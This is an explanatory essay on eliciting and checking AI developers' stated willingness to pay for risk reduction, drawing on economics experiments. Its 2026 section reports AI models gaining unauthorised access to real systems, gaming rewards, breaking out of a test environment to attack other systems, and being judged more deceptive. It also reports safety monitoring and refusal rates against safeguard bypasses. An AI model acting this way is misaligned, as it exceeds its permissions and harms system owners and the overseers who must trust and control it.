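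To test the trade-off between cost and risk, a researcher could give developers an imaginary allowance and let them divide it between keeping the money and lowering the risk, changing the price of each point of risk reduction each time. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, used a similar task with 1,055 Chinese supermarket customers, who made 22 decisions about dividing tokens between two accounts with changing exchange rates. The study also reports the *Houtman–Maks index*, the largest share of a person's choices that are consistent with each other. This index is easier to interpret when each developer makes only six or eight choices, because it shows how many answers the researcher would have to drop to make the rest consistent.

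Many papers interpret a score of 0.8 to mean that the person wastes 20% of their money. Echenique objects that money is wasted only if the person had a goal they could have reached for less, and no utility function fits these choices. The size of the saving is also ambiguous, because buying both quarters' purchases at the second quarter's prices would cost $18 million instead of $20 million, but buying each quarter's purchases at the other quarter's prices would cost $13 million.

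The index can also rank people wrongly. Echenique describes Alice, who follows one set of preferences in nine periods out of ten, and Bob, who switches between two sets every period. Both score 0.8. *Revealed Rationality* notes that a person can score 1 and still violate the axiom. This would happen to the safety team if the mixture had cost exactly $10 million in the second quarter, because the slightest reduction in *e* would then remove the contradiction. *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (2024) allows a separate fraction for each choice, which could help a researcher find the cost at which a developer's answers become inconsistent.

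The index's biggest limitation for safety costs is that it gives a perfect score to stable but implausible preferences. If the second respondent really wanted only 0.4 points for a fifth of the budget and chose accordingly every time, their index would be 1. An engineer whose whole scale started from an arbitrary number would also score 1. The index detects only contradictions, so the researcher still needs the slope test and the comparison of first answers to detect the other two problems.

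A researcher also can't measure a developer's consistency on an easier task and assume it carries over. Chen and colleagues compared participants' consistency scores with scores based on two years of their meat and vegetable purchases and found no correlation. Scores on different tasks within an experiment were moderately correlated.

### Comparing projects in pairs

Researchers close to AI safety have already taken a test of this general kind. In *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers* (2022), Nuño Sempere asked six researchers from the effective altruism movement to compare 15 pieces of research, ranging from an online comment to Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory. An app showed them two pieces at a time and asked how many times as valuable one was as the other.

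Such ratios should multiply. One researcher rated a document, M, twice as valuable as L, L 100 times as valuable as K, and K twice as valuable as J. That makes M 400 times as valuable as J, but when comparing the two directly, the researcher said 33. Another tried especially hard to be consistent and mostly succeeded, yet one of his direct comparisons gave a ratio of 10 where the steps in between implied 50,000. The six agreed fairly well on the order of the documents but not on how much more valuable one was than another. For one researcher, the most valuable document was worth about 100,000 times as much as the least valuable, while for another it was worth trillions of times as much.

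The app sorted the documents in a way that prevented anyone from ranking A above B, B above C and C above A, so the orderly rankings don't show that the researchers would have avoided such cycles on their own. A survey of developers could use the multiplication test without the sorting. It would ask how many times larger the risk reduction should be for a cost of 5% than for 1%, for 20% than for 5%, and for 20% than for 1%. The log developer would answer about 5.1, 4.4 and 22, and the first two multiplied together give about 22.

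Later that year, Sempere ran a second experiment on actual AI safety spending, *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*. Six researchers estimated the relative value of nine grants. In the first method, they compared grants in pairs with the app. In the second, they built a tree, comparing each grant with a reference grant and the reference grants with a year of Paul Christiano's work. Five people completed both methods, each time giving a range they were 90% sure contained the value. In 19 of 45 cases, a person's two ranges for the same grant didn't overlap.

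After an hour of discussion, the participants' final estimates mostly agreed. Sempere considers this a weak sign of accuracy, since people may have learned from each other or given in to social pressure. Estimates also agree more easily when their ranges are wide, and one participant's final range for a grant ran from 0.1 to 1,000. More importantly for a consistency test, people can converge on a number without fixing the contradictions in their own answers.

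Some of the inconsistency may have come from the instructions. Sempere doesn't remember making clear whether participants should estimate a grant's actual value or its expected value, and these can be very different when most grants achieve little and a few achieve a lot. A participant who used one meaning in the app and the other in the tree would seem inconsistent. Participants also had no cost to weigh, so the experiments show how hard it is for knowledgeable people to put consistent numbers on safety work, but not how their willingness to pay would change with price.

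### When only a few people can answer

Perhaps a few dozen people at the leading AI companies influence how much those companies spend on safety, and most will decline a survey. A small sample most weakens the comparison of first answers. In the Chengdu group that passed both tests, payments still differed from the fitted line by a typical factor of almost four. If developers' answers vary as much, thirty respondents split among three first costs would give a slope with a margin of error of about 0.4 either way, which is enough to distinguish 0.46 from 1.03. With twelve respondents, the margin would be about 0.7, too wide to distinguish them.

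Respondents from one company also share managers, information and perhaps opinions, so twelve people from three companies may provide little more evidence than three people. The researcher should at least randomise which cost each respondent sees first within each company. Otherwise, if most of the people who saw 20% first work for the most cautious company, the effect of its culture will look like an effect of cost.

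With a very small group, a researcher can calculate an exact probability without assuming anything about how answers vary. Suppose three of six executives see the 1% cost first, the other three see 20% first, and the researcher converts each first answer into an implied price. There are 20 ways to pick three people from six, and if the executives' prices don't depend on cost, each set of three is equally likely to have the highest prices. The chance that the three who saw 20% first have the highest prices is therefore 1 in 20. That result would be fairly good evidence that thresholds rise too slowly, but if even one of those three had a lower price than someone who saw 1% first, the test would be inconclusive.

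Tests within one person don't depend on the number of respondents. If a chief executive alone decides, the researcher needs only enough answers from the chief executive. Giving those answers takes time and attention. Sempere's participants each spent two to three hours on nine grants. In the French survey, the slope was 0.44 when the regression included every answer, compared with 0.69 for the first answers and the household question, and Hammitt and Herrera-Araujo suggest that people may have grown tired. With executives, two short sessions a week apart would probably work better than one long one, with the five thresholds in the first and the checks in the second.

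## Can inconsistent answers be corrected?

When a developer's thresholds contradict each other, the best remedy depends on the cause. A respondent who misreads small probabilities needs to see them presented more clearly, while someone who has never put a price on a risk may need practice doing so. If the contradiction remains, the researcher can point it out and ask which answer should change. The evidence on these remedies comes mostly from students and members of the public, not from AI developers.

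### Pictures of small risks

In preliminary results from the airbag survey described earlier, doubling the risk reduction raised the amount people would pay far more among those shown a sheet of dots than among those shown no picture. In the published analysis, *Valuing Mortality-Risk Reduction*, Corso, Hammitt and Graham (2001) found that people shown any of the three pictures would pay more for the larger reduction, but they found no such sensitivity among people shown no picture. Payments were consistent with proportionality to the risk reduction in the groups shown the dots or the logarithmic scale, but not in the group shown the linear scale.

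"Consistent with" is a weak result in groups this small. In Hsu's published preliminary data, the margin of error for the logarithmic scale included increases from 12% to 143%.

Words seem to help less than pictures. Hammitt and Graham had earlier compared each risk with a number of minutes in a year, so that 20 chances in 100,000 became 105 minutes. People who heard these comparisons were no more sensitive to the size of the risk reduction than people who didn't.

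For the AI testing programme, a researcher could show the baseline risk of 3.0% as a grid of 1,000 squares with 30 coloured. The second respondent from the earlier examples, who wants risk reductions of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 percentage points at costs of 1%, 5% and 20% of budget, would then be asking to remove one, two and four coloured squares. Somebody who sees that a fifth of the budget would remove only four of the 30 may want to reconsider. But the grid doesn't show how much removing a square is worth, and engineers who already understand the numbers will probably gain less from it than the public does.

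### Practice

If people answer badly because the question is new to them, their answers should settle down after a few similar questions. Bateman, Burgess and colleagues (2008), in *Learning design contingent valuation (LDCV)*, tested this idea against the view that people already have settled values, which a single yes/no question can reveal, and against coherent arbitrariness, in which answers are orderly but depend on an arbitrary first number. They rejected both alternatives because, as people repeated the task and learned from it, their answers moved towards what standard theory predicts. They also report that this design removed the anchoring usually found when one yes/no question about price follows another.

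This is hard to reconcile with the noise experiments, where people priced noises nine times in a row and still disagreed on the prices as much as they had at the start. People may learn from practice how a type of question works, but not what an unfamiliar thing is worth to them.

Other evidence on repetition is mixed. *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) reviews several experiments in which people faced the same gambles repeatedly. Their choices usually moved closer to expected utility, but in some experiments only when people saw how their gambles turned out, and large deviations typically remained. In a study by Breig and Feldman, participants made 25 risky choices twice and could then revise some of them. Their score on a version of Afriat's index, where 1 means fully consistent, rose from 0.68 to 0.76. AI developers can practise answering the questions,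 but they can't see the outcomes of a hundred model releases with and without a safety measure.

A survey could still open with two or three practice questions about a different harm, such as the theft of a model, and randomly vary the costs in them. If engineers who practised on high costs later give different thresholds from those who practised on low costs, the practice has only supplied a new anchor. This check is needed because consistent values can still be arbitrary, shaped by the price that came just before, as Aravena, Hutchinson and colleagues note in *Testing preference formation in learning design contingent valuation (LDCV)*.

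Asking people to write down their reasons before they choose is another way to slow them down. Benjamin and colleagues found only two papers that tried this with risky choices. Both tested whether people choose differently when the same outcomes are described as lives saved or as lives lost. Writing reasons removed the difference in one paper and only reduced it in the other. Writing reasons also makes people worse at some tasks, so a more carefully explained threshold isn't necessarily a better one.

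### Splitting the question in two

Economists who estimate the value of road safety sometimes avoid asking about small probabilities by using a *chained method*, which replaces one hard question with two easier ones. The first is about a lesser harm that is certain to happen, and the second compares that harm with a serious one.

For the testing programme, the lesser harm could be a cyberattack that causes $100 million in damage. The researcher first asks the engineer what share of the budget the company should give up to prevent this attack if it would otherwise certainly happen. She says 6%. The researcher then asks her to compare the certain $100 million attack with a gamble that leads either to a $10 billion attack or to no attack at all. She finds the two equally bad when the chance of the $10 billion attack is 1%, so she considers the larger attack 100 times as bad. Multiplying the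 two answers gives the price of preventing a certain $10 billion attack:

6% of budget × 100 = 600% of budget

No company could pay 600% of its budget, but this figure is only a step in the calculation. Dividing it by 100 percentage points of probability gives 6% of budget per point, the engineer's price from the earlier examples.

Any error in one step carries over to the result. If she had said 2% instead of 1% in the second step, her price would have been 3% of budget per point instead of 6%. Her answers in the second step can also contradict each other. Suppose the researcher adds a $1 billion attack between the $100 million and $10 billion ones. The engineer says that a 100% chance of the $100 million attack is as bad as a 20% chance of the $1 billion attack, and that a 100% chance of the $1 billion attack is as bad as a 20% chance of the $10 billion attack. Together these answers make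 the $100 million attack as bad as a 4% chance of the $10 billion attack, although she said 1% when she compared the two directly. Her price is then 6% of budget per point based on the direct comparison, but 1.5% based on the two smaller comparisons.

The chained method's thresholds are also consistent only because the researcher calculates them all from a single price. With log utility, the engineer's two original answers imply thresholds of 0.16 points at a cost of 1% of budget, 0.83 at 5% and 3.6 at 20%. The last threshold is higher than the baseline risk of 3.0%, which implies that she should refuse to spend 20% of the budget on any measure. To find out whether she agrees with these thresholds, the researcher has to ask her about at least one of the costs directly.

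### Ranges and repeated answers

Some contradictions arise because respondents have to name an exact threshold when they have only a rough one in mind. The researcher can instead ask for two numbers at each cost: the smallest risk reduction for which the respondent would definitely accept the measure, and the largest for which they would definitely refuse it. Respondents are unsure about reductions between the two.

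The second respondent's answers can all come from one log developer if each of them could be off by a factor of about 2.4 in either direction:

| Cost (share of budget) | Stated threshold | Range | A consistent threshold inside the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 points | 0.04 to 0.24 | 0.04 |
| 5% | 0.2 points | 0.08 to 0.47 | 0.22 |
| 20% | 0.4 points | 0.17 to 0.94 | 0.94 |

Ranges this wide remove the contradiction, but they also discard much of the information. If asked about a measure that costs 5% of budget and removes 0.3 points, the respondent could only say that they don't know. With narrower ranges, say 1.5 times the stated threshold in either direction, no log developer fits the answers, and the contradiction remains. The researcher should collect the ranges before mentioning any conflict, since respondents could otherwise widen them to avoid it.

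Asking the same question again helps with random noise. The average of four separate answers is typically half as far from a person's own threshold as one answer is. Repeated answers can also correct a statistical error that noise causes when researchers compare two sets of answers. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether developers who demand more than their colleagues at a 5% cost also demand proportionally more at a 20% cost. For consistent developers, a regression of the logarithm of one threshold on the logarithm of the other should have a slope of 1. But if developers' true thresholds at 5% differ by a typical 0.6 on the log scale, and each answer contains noise of 0.3, the slope will come out at only:

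0.6² / (0.6² + 0.3²) = 0.8

The more cautious developers would seem to lose some of their caution at high costs, although only the noise has created that pattern. With two answers to the 5% question, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and one answer to the 20% question, *y*, all in logarithms, the researcher can remove the error:

slope = cov(*y*, *x*₂) / cov(*x*₁, *x*₂)

Here cov, the covariance, measures how much two sets of answers vary together. Noise that is unrelated across answers adds nothing to either covariance on average, so the slope returns to 1. If respondents remember their first answer, or the same anchor affects both answers, the formula will count that shared error as a real preference.

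This correction doesn't make the second respondent's answers consistent. In the slope test described earlier, the researcher sets the cost exactly, so noise in the thresholds makes the slope less precise but doesn't bias it downward. Someone who keeps answering about 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 will still have a slope of about 0.46, however often the researcher asks.

### Showing people their own contradictions

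If a contradiction still remains, the researcher can let the respondent resolve it. Benjamin and colleagues report that Kenneth MacCrimmon did this with business executives in 1968. The executives made choices, read arguments for and against the principles of decision theory, and discussed them with him for about half an hour. Most of their choices fitted the principles either at the start or after the discussion. Later researchers worried that he might have swayed the executives.

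Benjamin and colleagues used a computer instead of a conversation. They asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical choices about investing for retirement, and presented the same investments in several ways. For instance, one version showed a gamble in two stages, and another showed the final odds that those stages produce. Students who chose differently in the two versions saw both choices side by side and had to say whether the situations were different enough to justify different choices. Those who thought the choices should match could then pick either option for both versions, or change their minds about matching and keep both choices or switch both. Two to four weeks later, 237 students repeated the procedure with new choices.

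Those 237 students resolved 46% of the conflicts they saw. They contradicted themselves in 22.4% of the comparisons where a contradiction was possible at the start, and in 8.4% by the end of the second visit. Circular rankings, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, were easier to fix. When the computer offered to let students rank the options involved, they did so 73% of the time.

Some of the improvement wore off between visits, but students still contradicted themselves less often at the start of the second visit than at the start of the first. This was also true of students who faced different sums of money the second time, so they had probably learned to take more care rather than remembered their earlier answers.

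When students revised a choice, the most common reason they gave was that they had made a mistake (46%). Another 38% said that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues count both reasons as support for consistency, but students who gave the second may have either discovered a preference or formed one on the spot. Students explained 57% of the conflicts they left unchanged by saying that the situations really were different, and 25% by saying that some of the options were equally good.

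Students broke one principle about as often at the end (14.2% of the time) as at the start (13.9%). The principle is that a later choice shouldn't depend on whether the person gave up a safe investment to get there. A developer that has already turned down a profitable launch might similarly want something different from one that never had the option, and a researcher who corrected this as a mistake could be removing a real preference.

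Students revised towards the riskier investment on average. Benjamin and colleagues attribute this to fewer errors. In their statistical model, the variance of the errors fell by about 70% and the underlying attitude to risk didn't change. They were surprised that students didn't tend to move towards their own choices in the simpler versions. So when the answers to an easy question and a hard one conflict, a researcher can't assume that the answer to the easy one is the true one.

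In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) first showed 110 people, mostly students, six rules of consistent choice. For each rule, they asked whether a computer should apply it on the person's behalf or whether the person wanted to choose for themselves. Real money could depend on the answer. People accepted each rule about 85% of the time. The participants then chose between gambles, and they broke the rules they had accepted 30% of the time and the rules they had declined 24% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance.

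Participants then saw each conflict between their choices and a rule they had accepted. They changed the choices to fit the rule in 47% of cases, gave up the rule in 13% and left the conflict unresolved in 37%. Tiredness may explain some of the unresolved cases. In a version where choosing for oneself cost $1, people left 33% of conflicts unresolved the first time they saw one for a given rule and 65% the last time.

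An experiment by Frederick and Read comes closer to the problem of safety costs, because it concerns a trade-off that changes with the amount at stake. People usually demand proportionally more for waiting to receive $10 than for waiting to receive $1,000. When Frederick and Read asked some participants about both amounts together, making the difference visible, the difference didn't shrink at all. Those participants either rejected the idea that the proportions should match or didn't notice that it applied. So putting the 1% and 20% questions on one page may not be enough, and the researcher should spell out what the two answers imply.

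### A revision session for the second respondent

The researcher could present the second respondent's contradiction like this:

> You would accept a cost of 20% of budget to remove 0.4 points of risk, but refuse a cost of 1% to remove 0.09 points. Twenty measures like the second would together cost 20% and remove up to 1.8 points. Do you think the situations are different enough to justify your answers, or would you like to change an answer?

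The wording avoids "but" because Benjamin and colleagues used that word between the two choices on their own screen and later decided that it hinted at an error. The researcher should also randomise which answer comes first, in case people defend the one they read first.

Nothing in the contradiction shows which answer is wrong. The respondent may decide that a fifth of the budget would mean cancelling the next model, and that four chances in 1,000 are too little in return. The 20% threshold then has to rise. But the respondent may equally say that 0.1 points was just the smallest number that seemed worth mentioning, and that 1% of budget would be a bargain for much less. In that case the 1% threshold has to fall. The table shows where each decision leads for someone with log utility:

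| Answer the respondent keeps | Threshold at 1% | Threshold at 5% | Threshold at 20% | Implied price at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points at 1% | 0.10 points | 0.51 points | 2.2 points | 9% of budget per point |
| 0.2 points at 5% | 0.04 points | 0.20 points | 0.87 points | 23% of budget per point |
| 0.4 points at 20% | 0.02 points | 0.09 points | 0.40 points | 50% of budget per point |

All three rows are consistent, but a respondent who ends up in the last row would pay more than five times as much for safety as one who ends up in the first. A researcher who always kept the low-cost answer because that question seems easier would therefore estimate a much lower willingness to pay than one who always kept the high-cost answer.

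Two yes/no questions about a new cost can help the respondent choose among the three rows. At 10% of budget, the rows imply thresholds of 1.05, 0.41 and 0.19 points. The researcher first asks whether the respondent would accept a measure that costs 10% and removes 0.6 points. A no points to the first row. After a yes, the researcher asks the same question with a reduction of 0.3 points. A no then points to the middle row, and a yes to the last. The respondent should see the resulting thresholds and confirm them, as the students did with their revised choices.

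The respondent may also prefer to keep all three original answers, perhaps because they think only large safety programmes impress regulators. They would then be valuing the programme for something other than the risk it removes, so the researcher should record the explanation and leave the thresholds as they are.

### Do people revise to please the interviewer?

A respondent who has just learned that two of their answers conflict may change one because the researcher seems to want them to. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) objects that the main existing approaches all involve some sort of "education" or "preaching".

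Benjamin and colleagues tried to measure this pressure. They also asked students to reconsider a random quarter of the pairs that were already consistent, and students changed only 1.9% of these. People evidently don't change their answers just because they are asked again. But a student who wanted to please the researchers by being consistent would also fix the conflicting pairs and leave the others alone, so this control doesn't rule out the objection. Few students admitted to guessing what the researchers wanted, and they gave this reason more often for keeping a conflict (3%) than for resolving one (1%). People may not notice or admit such pressure, though, and Benjamin and colleagues put little weight on these reports.

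As a tougher control, Nielsen and Rehbeck mixed the sensible rules with opposite ones, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, you prefer C to A". If people only want to obey, they should change their choices to fit these absurd rules too. About a tenth of people accepted each absurd rule. The table shows what people did when their choices broke a rule they had accepted. It includes a later online experiment with 500 people that tested only *independence*, the rule that someone who prefers A to B should still prefer A after both are mixed with the same chance of getting C.

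| Rule that the choices broke | Changed choices to fit the rule | Gave up the rule | Left the conflict | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six sensible rules, laboratory | 47% | 13% | 37% | 3% |
| Their opposites, laboratory | 20% | 35% | 33% | 11% |
| Independence, online | 31% | 24% | 40% | 5% |
| Opposite of independence, online | 31% | 22% | 41% | 6% |

In the laboratory, people were much more willing to follow the sensible rules than their opposites, so a wish to obey can't fully explain their choices. Online, they followed independence and its opposite equally often. Nielsen and Rehbeck attribute this to noisier answers from less attentive participants. That is plausible, but the online revisions still aren't evidence that people saw their violations of independence as mistakes. Even in the laboratory, the difference for independence was small enough to be due to chance. Independence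 is also among the harder rules to grasp. Consistency across costs is probably harder to see than a circular ranking, so researchers surveying developers can't assume that revisions will be as meaningful as they were for the simplest rules.

Arguments for and against independence are difficult to balance, though presenting both might seem fairer. In 1974, Slovic and Tversky gave people one argument for each side. Participants rated the argument against independence as more convincing in both problems they saw, even though most had followed independence in one of them.

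A workable control for developers would be to show each respondent one of two opposing principles, chosen at random, before they revise their answers. One could be that a measure costing five times as much should remove at least five times as much risk, and the other that larger programmes deserve more generous terms. If as many respondents revise towards the second principle as towards the first, the session is measuring compliance.

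### Consistent answers can still be wrong

A computer could make every respondent's answers consistent by fitting a curve to them, without asking any more questions. The log curve that best fits the second respondent's three answers gives thresholds of 0.04, 0.21 and 0.92 points. These are perfectly consistent, but the first is less than half the respondent's original answer and the last is more than twice the original. The fitting also provides no new information about what the respondent wants. Much the same is true when a respondent adjusts the numbers to end an awkward conversation.

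One sign of a real preference is that a person makes the same choice again on another day. Benjamin and colleagues found that 68.1% of students' choices matched across the two visits before any revision, and 72.2% did after revision. The increase is unlikely to be chance, but it is small compared with the fall of almost two-thirds in contradictions. Many students had become consistent within each visit without settling on the same choices both times. The different sums of money explain only part of the remaining mismatch, because even among students who faced the same sums, 77.7% of choices matched after revision, up from 72.5%.

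A researcher can run a similar test on the second respondent. If the respondent keeps 0.4 points at 20% and lowers the other thresholds, then a week later they should accept a measure that costs 10% of budget and removes 0.25 points. If they keep 0.1 points at 1%, they should refuse it. The question should describe a new measure and leave out the earlier numbers, because an engineer who saw them could work out the expected answer and give it whether or not they agree with it. The researcher should also report the original thresholds next to the revised ones, so that readers can see how much the result depends on the revision.

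Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that revised choices are closer to what people really want. They suggest checking whether people's later real-life decisions follow the revised choices. For an AI company, that would mean seeing which safety measures it later adopts and at what cost, then checking whether the revised thresholds predict those decisions better than the original ones.

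## Do stated trade-offs match what developers do?

People tend to say in surveys that they would pay more than they actually do, a gap economists call *hypothetical bias*. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) combined 77 studies and found that people overstated what they would pay by 21% on average. The gap was larger when researchers inferred prices from choices than when they asked for a price directly. An earlier meta-analysis by Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2005) put the median overstatement at 35%, though a few studies found gaps several times as large. These figures come mostly from people spending their own money, so they are only a rough guide to what companies would do.

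If the overstatement is proportionally the same at every cost, the consistency tests still work. Suppose the log developer from the earlier examples exaggerates by 21% how much it cares about a catastrophe. Its thresholds at 1%, 5% and 20% of budget fall from 0.10, 0.51 and 2.2 points to 0.08, 0.42 and 1.8, and the slope stays at 1.03.

A bias that grows with the cost is more troublesome. An executive who often approves spending 1% of budget may accurately say what risk reduction would justify it, yet greatly overstate their willingness to spend 20%. If the log developer reported its concern accurately at 1% of budget but exaggerated it 2.6-fold at 5% and 5.6-fold at 20%, its answers would almost exactly match the second respondent's 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 points.

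Researchers have three common remedies. The simplest is a reminder before the question, for example that people often accept costs in surveys that their company would later reject. Reminders have worked in some experiments and failed in others. The second is to ask respondents how certain they are, and count a yes only if they are fairly sure. If 30 of 50 engineers would spend 2% of budget on a testing programme, but only 18 of them rate their certainty at 8 or more out of 10, support falls from 60% to 36%. The cutoff is a weak point, because researchers need data on real decisions to find out which cutoff predicts them best. The third is to ask respondents to sign an oath to answer truthfully. An oath may make an engineer think harder about her answer, but she can't promise that her company will act on it.

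### Reasons to shade an answer

Company staff may also deliberately misstate what they would accept. An executive who expects investors or regulators to read the results has a reason to sound generous, but may name a low figure if regulators might turn the answers into a spending requirement. A safety researcher who wants a bigger team may name a high one. Averaging the answers won't necessarily cancel these errors.

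Anonymity protects reputations, but it doesn't remove the motive to influence policy, because an anonymous answer still affects the average. Answers about past events are harder to distort. A researcher could ask for the longest delay the company accepted for safety in the past year and check the answer against the company's records.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts grade AI companies, concludes that reassuring messages from the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI don't match the companies' commercial and political behavior. Developers might answer a confidential survey more frankly than they speak in public, but this mismatch is still a good reason to compare what they say with what they give up for lower risk.

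### What safety cost in 2026

Several decisions in 2026 required a visible sacrifice. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the developer platform Hugging Face while taking a hacking test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then paused reinforcement learning (training a model with rewards for completing tasks) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also held back its largest planned training run. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company restarted that run on August 28.

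Anthropic also had incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused its higher-risk training environments (the practice tasks that models learn from) for several weeks. Earlier that year, it had thrown away three days of training in February after a model learned to game its rewards, and in April it had stopped changing its training environments for about a month while it repaired them.

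| Decision | Published cost | Published evidence about safety |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning on models for release | Two weeks | No estimate of the effect on risk |
| OpenAI monitors its models' reasoning and actions | About 20% of the inference compute it monitors | Aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes |
| OpenAI delays parts of Astra's development and release | Several weeks | Astra refuses 91.5% of test requests designed to get around its cyber safeguards, against 59% for an earlier model |
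| Anthropic discards training | Three days | The earlier version hadn't learned the behaviour |
| Anthropic freezes its training environments | About a month | Staff flagged over 10% of environments |
| Anthropic moves staff to security, reliability and privacy | About 150 product engineers | Most teams met strict criteria before returning |
| Anthropic pauses higher-risk environments | Several weeks | New detector deployed; no estimate of the effect on risk |

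None of these entries gives a probability of harm with and without the measure. The Astra result comes closest to measuring an effect, since the share of requests that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%. But it compares two different models, so it doesn't show what the delay achieved. It also doesn't show how many real attackers would try, or how much damage they would do.

To test what its environment checks might prevent, Anthropic also trained a model on 80 flawed environments, in which models could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems, while the company's public models didn't misbehave to the same degree. This is evidence that the checks matter, but the comparison is extreme because a little over a tenth of the normal mix had problems. The experiment also doesn't show how likely a real attack is.

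In late September, OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain: "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off." The model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, according to the Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. OpenAI can keep selling the predecessor, so shelving Astra costs it only the extra profit the new model would have earned. If customers would barely have noticed the improvement, the decision cost OpenAI little, and we can learn little from it about how much the company would pay for safety.

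### How much can one pause reveal?

To estimate a range of implied prices for OpenAI's two-week pause, a researcher has to make assumptions about both the cost and the risk, because an implied price can't be calculated from cost alone.

Two weeks is 3.8% of a year, so the pause would have cost 3.8% of the annual research budget if all research had stopped and none of the lost work could be made up. But the pause covered only part of OpenAI's training, and staff could work on other things, so the cost may have been as low as 0.5%. Suppose the pause lowered the chance of a serious cyberattack by between 0.1 and 1 percentage points. Both this range and the 0.5% are assumptions, because OpenAI published no estimate of either.

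| Assumed cost | Price if the pause removed 0.1 points | Price if it removed 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% of budget | 5% of budget per point | 0.5% of budget per point |
| 3.8% of budget | 38% of budget per point | 3.8% of budget per point |

OpenAI accepted the pause, which on these assumptions shows only that it would pay at least 0.5% of budget per point of risk removed. An upper limit has to come from something the company turned down. OpenAI resumed this training after two weeks, so it turned down a longer pause. If another two weeks would have cost at most 3.8% of budget and removed at least 0.1 points, its implied price was below 38% per point. The range from 0.5% to 38% includes both the engineer's 6% and the log developer's 10%, so the pause is consistent with either. If the extra two weeks would have removed no risk, there is no upper limit.

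The pause followed a public incident, so outside pressure may have led OpenAI to spend money to satisfy critics as well as to lower risk. If OpenAI valued satisfying critics as much as lowering risk, even the lower limit of 0.5% is too high an estimate of what it would pay for lower risk alone.

Running costs may eventually be more informative than pauses. OpenAI's monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the *inference* (running the models) that it watches. If that inference used a quarter of the company's total compute, monitoring would use 5% of the total. The system sends suspicious activity through increasingly expensive checks, so OpenAI could record what each stage costs and how many real violations it catches. Adding an estimate of the harm those violations would have caused would give the price of preventing harm at each stage, including the most expensive one the company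 chose to keep.

### Do companies publish a risk tolerance?

Researchers would have to guess less if companies published how much risk they accept. The natural place to do so is a *safety framework*, a document in which a developer describes how it will identify and control severe risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The highest overall score was 34%, for Anthropic, and the median was 18%.

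None of the twelve combined a probability and a severity into a risk tolerance. Some defined only the severity. OpenAI counted harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or caused damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars, but gave no acceptable probability for it. xAI set a lower threshold for misuse of its models, at more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain attacks. Without probabilities, we can't tell which company would accept more risk, because one might tolerate a 1% chance of the harm it defined and the other only a one-in-a-million chance.

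The frameworks also had no measurable standards for safeguards on released models, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them. In deciding to release Astra, for example, OpenAI concluded that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The 91.5% refusal rate is evidence for that, but readers can't check whether 85% would also have been sufficient.

Meta came closer to weighing costs and benefits. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta considers potential benefits as well as risks when deciding how to release models below its most serious risk threshold. Stelling and colleagues note that Meta also hopes its framework will encourage research on quantifying benefits and risks. But a company can weigh the two without saying how much benefit it would give up for a given reduction in risk. The Future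 of Life Institute found in July 2026 that thresholds were still rarely quantitative, although several companies had published fuller frameworks.

### Clauses that depend on rivals

Some frameworks make safety spending depend on what other developers do. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of thirteen frameworks refer, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI's 2025 framework, for example, lets the company lower its requirements if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that lowering them wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it promises to announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor.

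Such a clause doesn't necessarily mean that a developer cares less about safety. Suppose a testing programme removes 0.5 points of risk when every developer has good safeguards. The engineer who would pay 6% of budget per point would spend 3% on it. If a rival then releases an equally capable model without safeguards, attackers can use that model instead, and the programme may remove only 0.1 points. The engineer would then spend 0.6% of budget, although her price per point hasn't changed. Somebody who saw only the spending could easily conclude that she cared less about safety.

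This argument works only if the developer is right about the rival. Williams and colleagues point out that companies struggle to judge their own models' capabilities, let alone those of other companies' models, and that competitors may keep their safeguards secret. Some harms, such as bad health advice, also grow with the number of users, so a second careless company adds to the harm the first is already causing. And if five companies in turn each accept another 0.2 points of risk because their own contribution looks minor, the total risk rises by a full point.

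Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy shows how such clauses can expand. The 2023 version allowed looser restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. From October 2024, Anthropic could consider lowering its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection.

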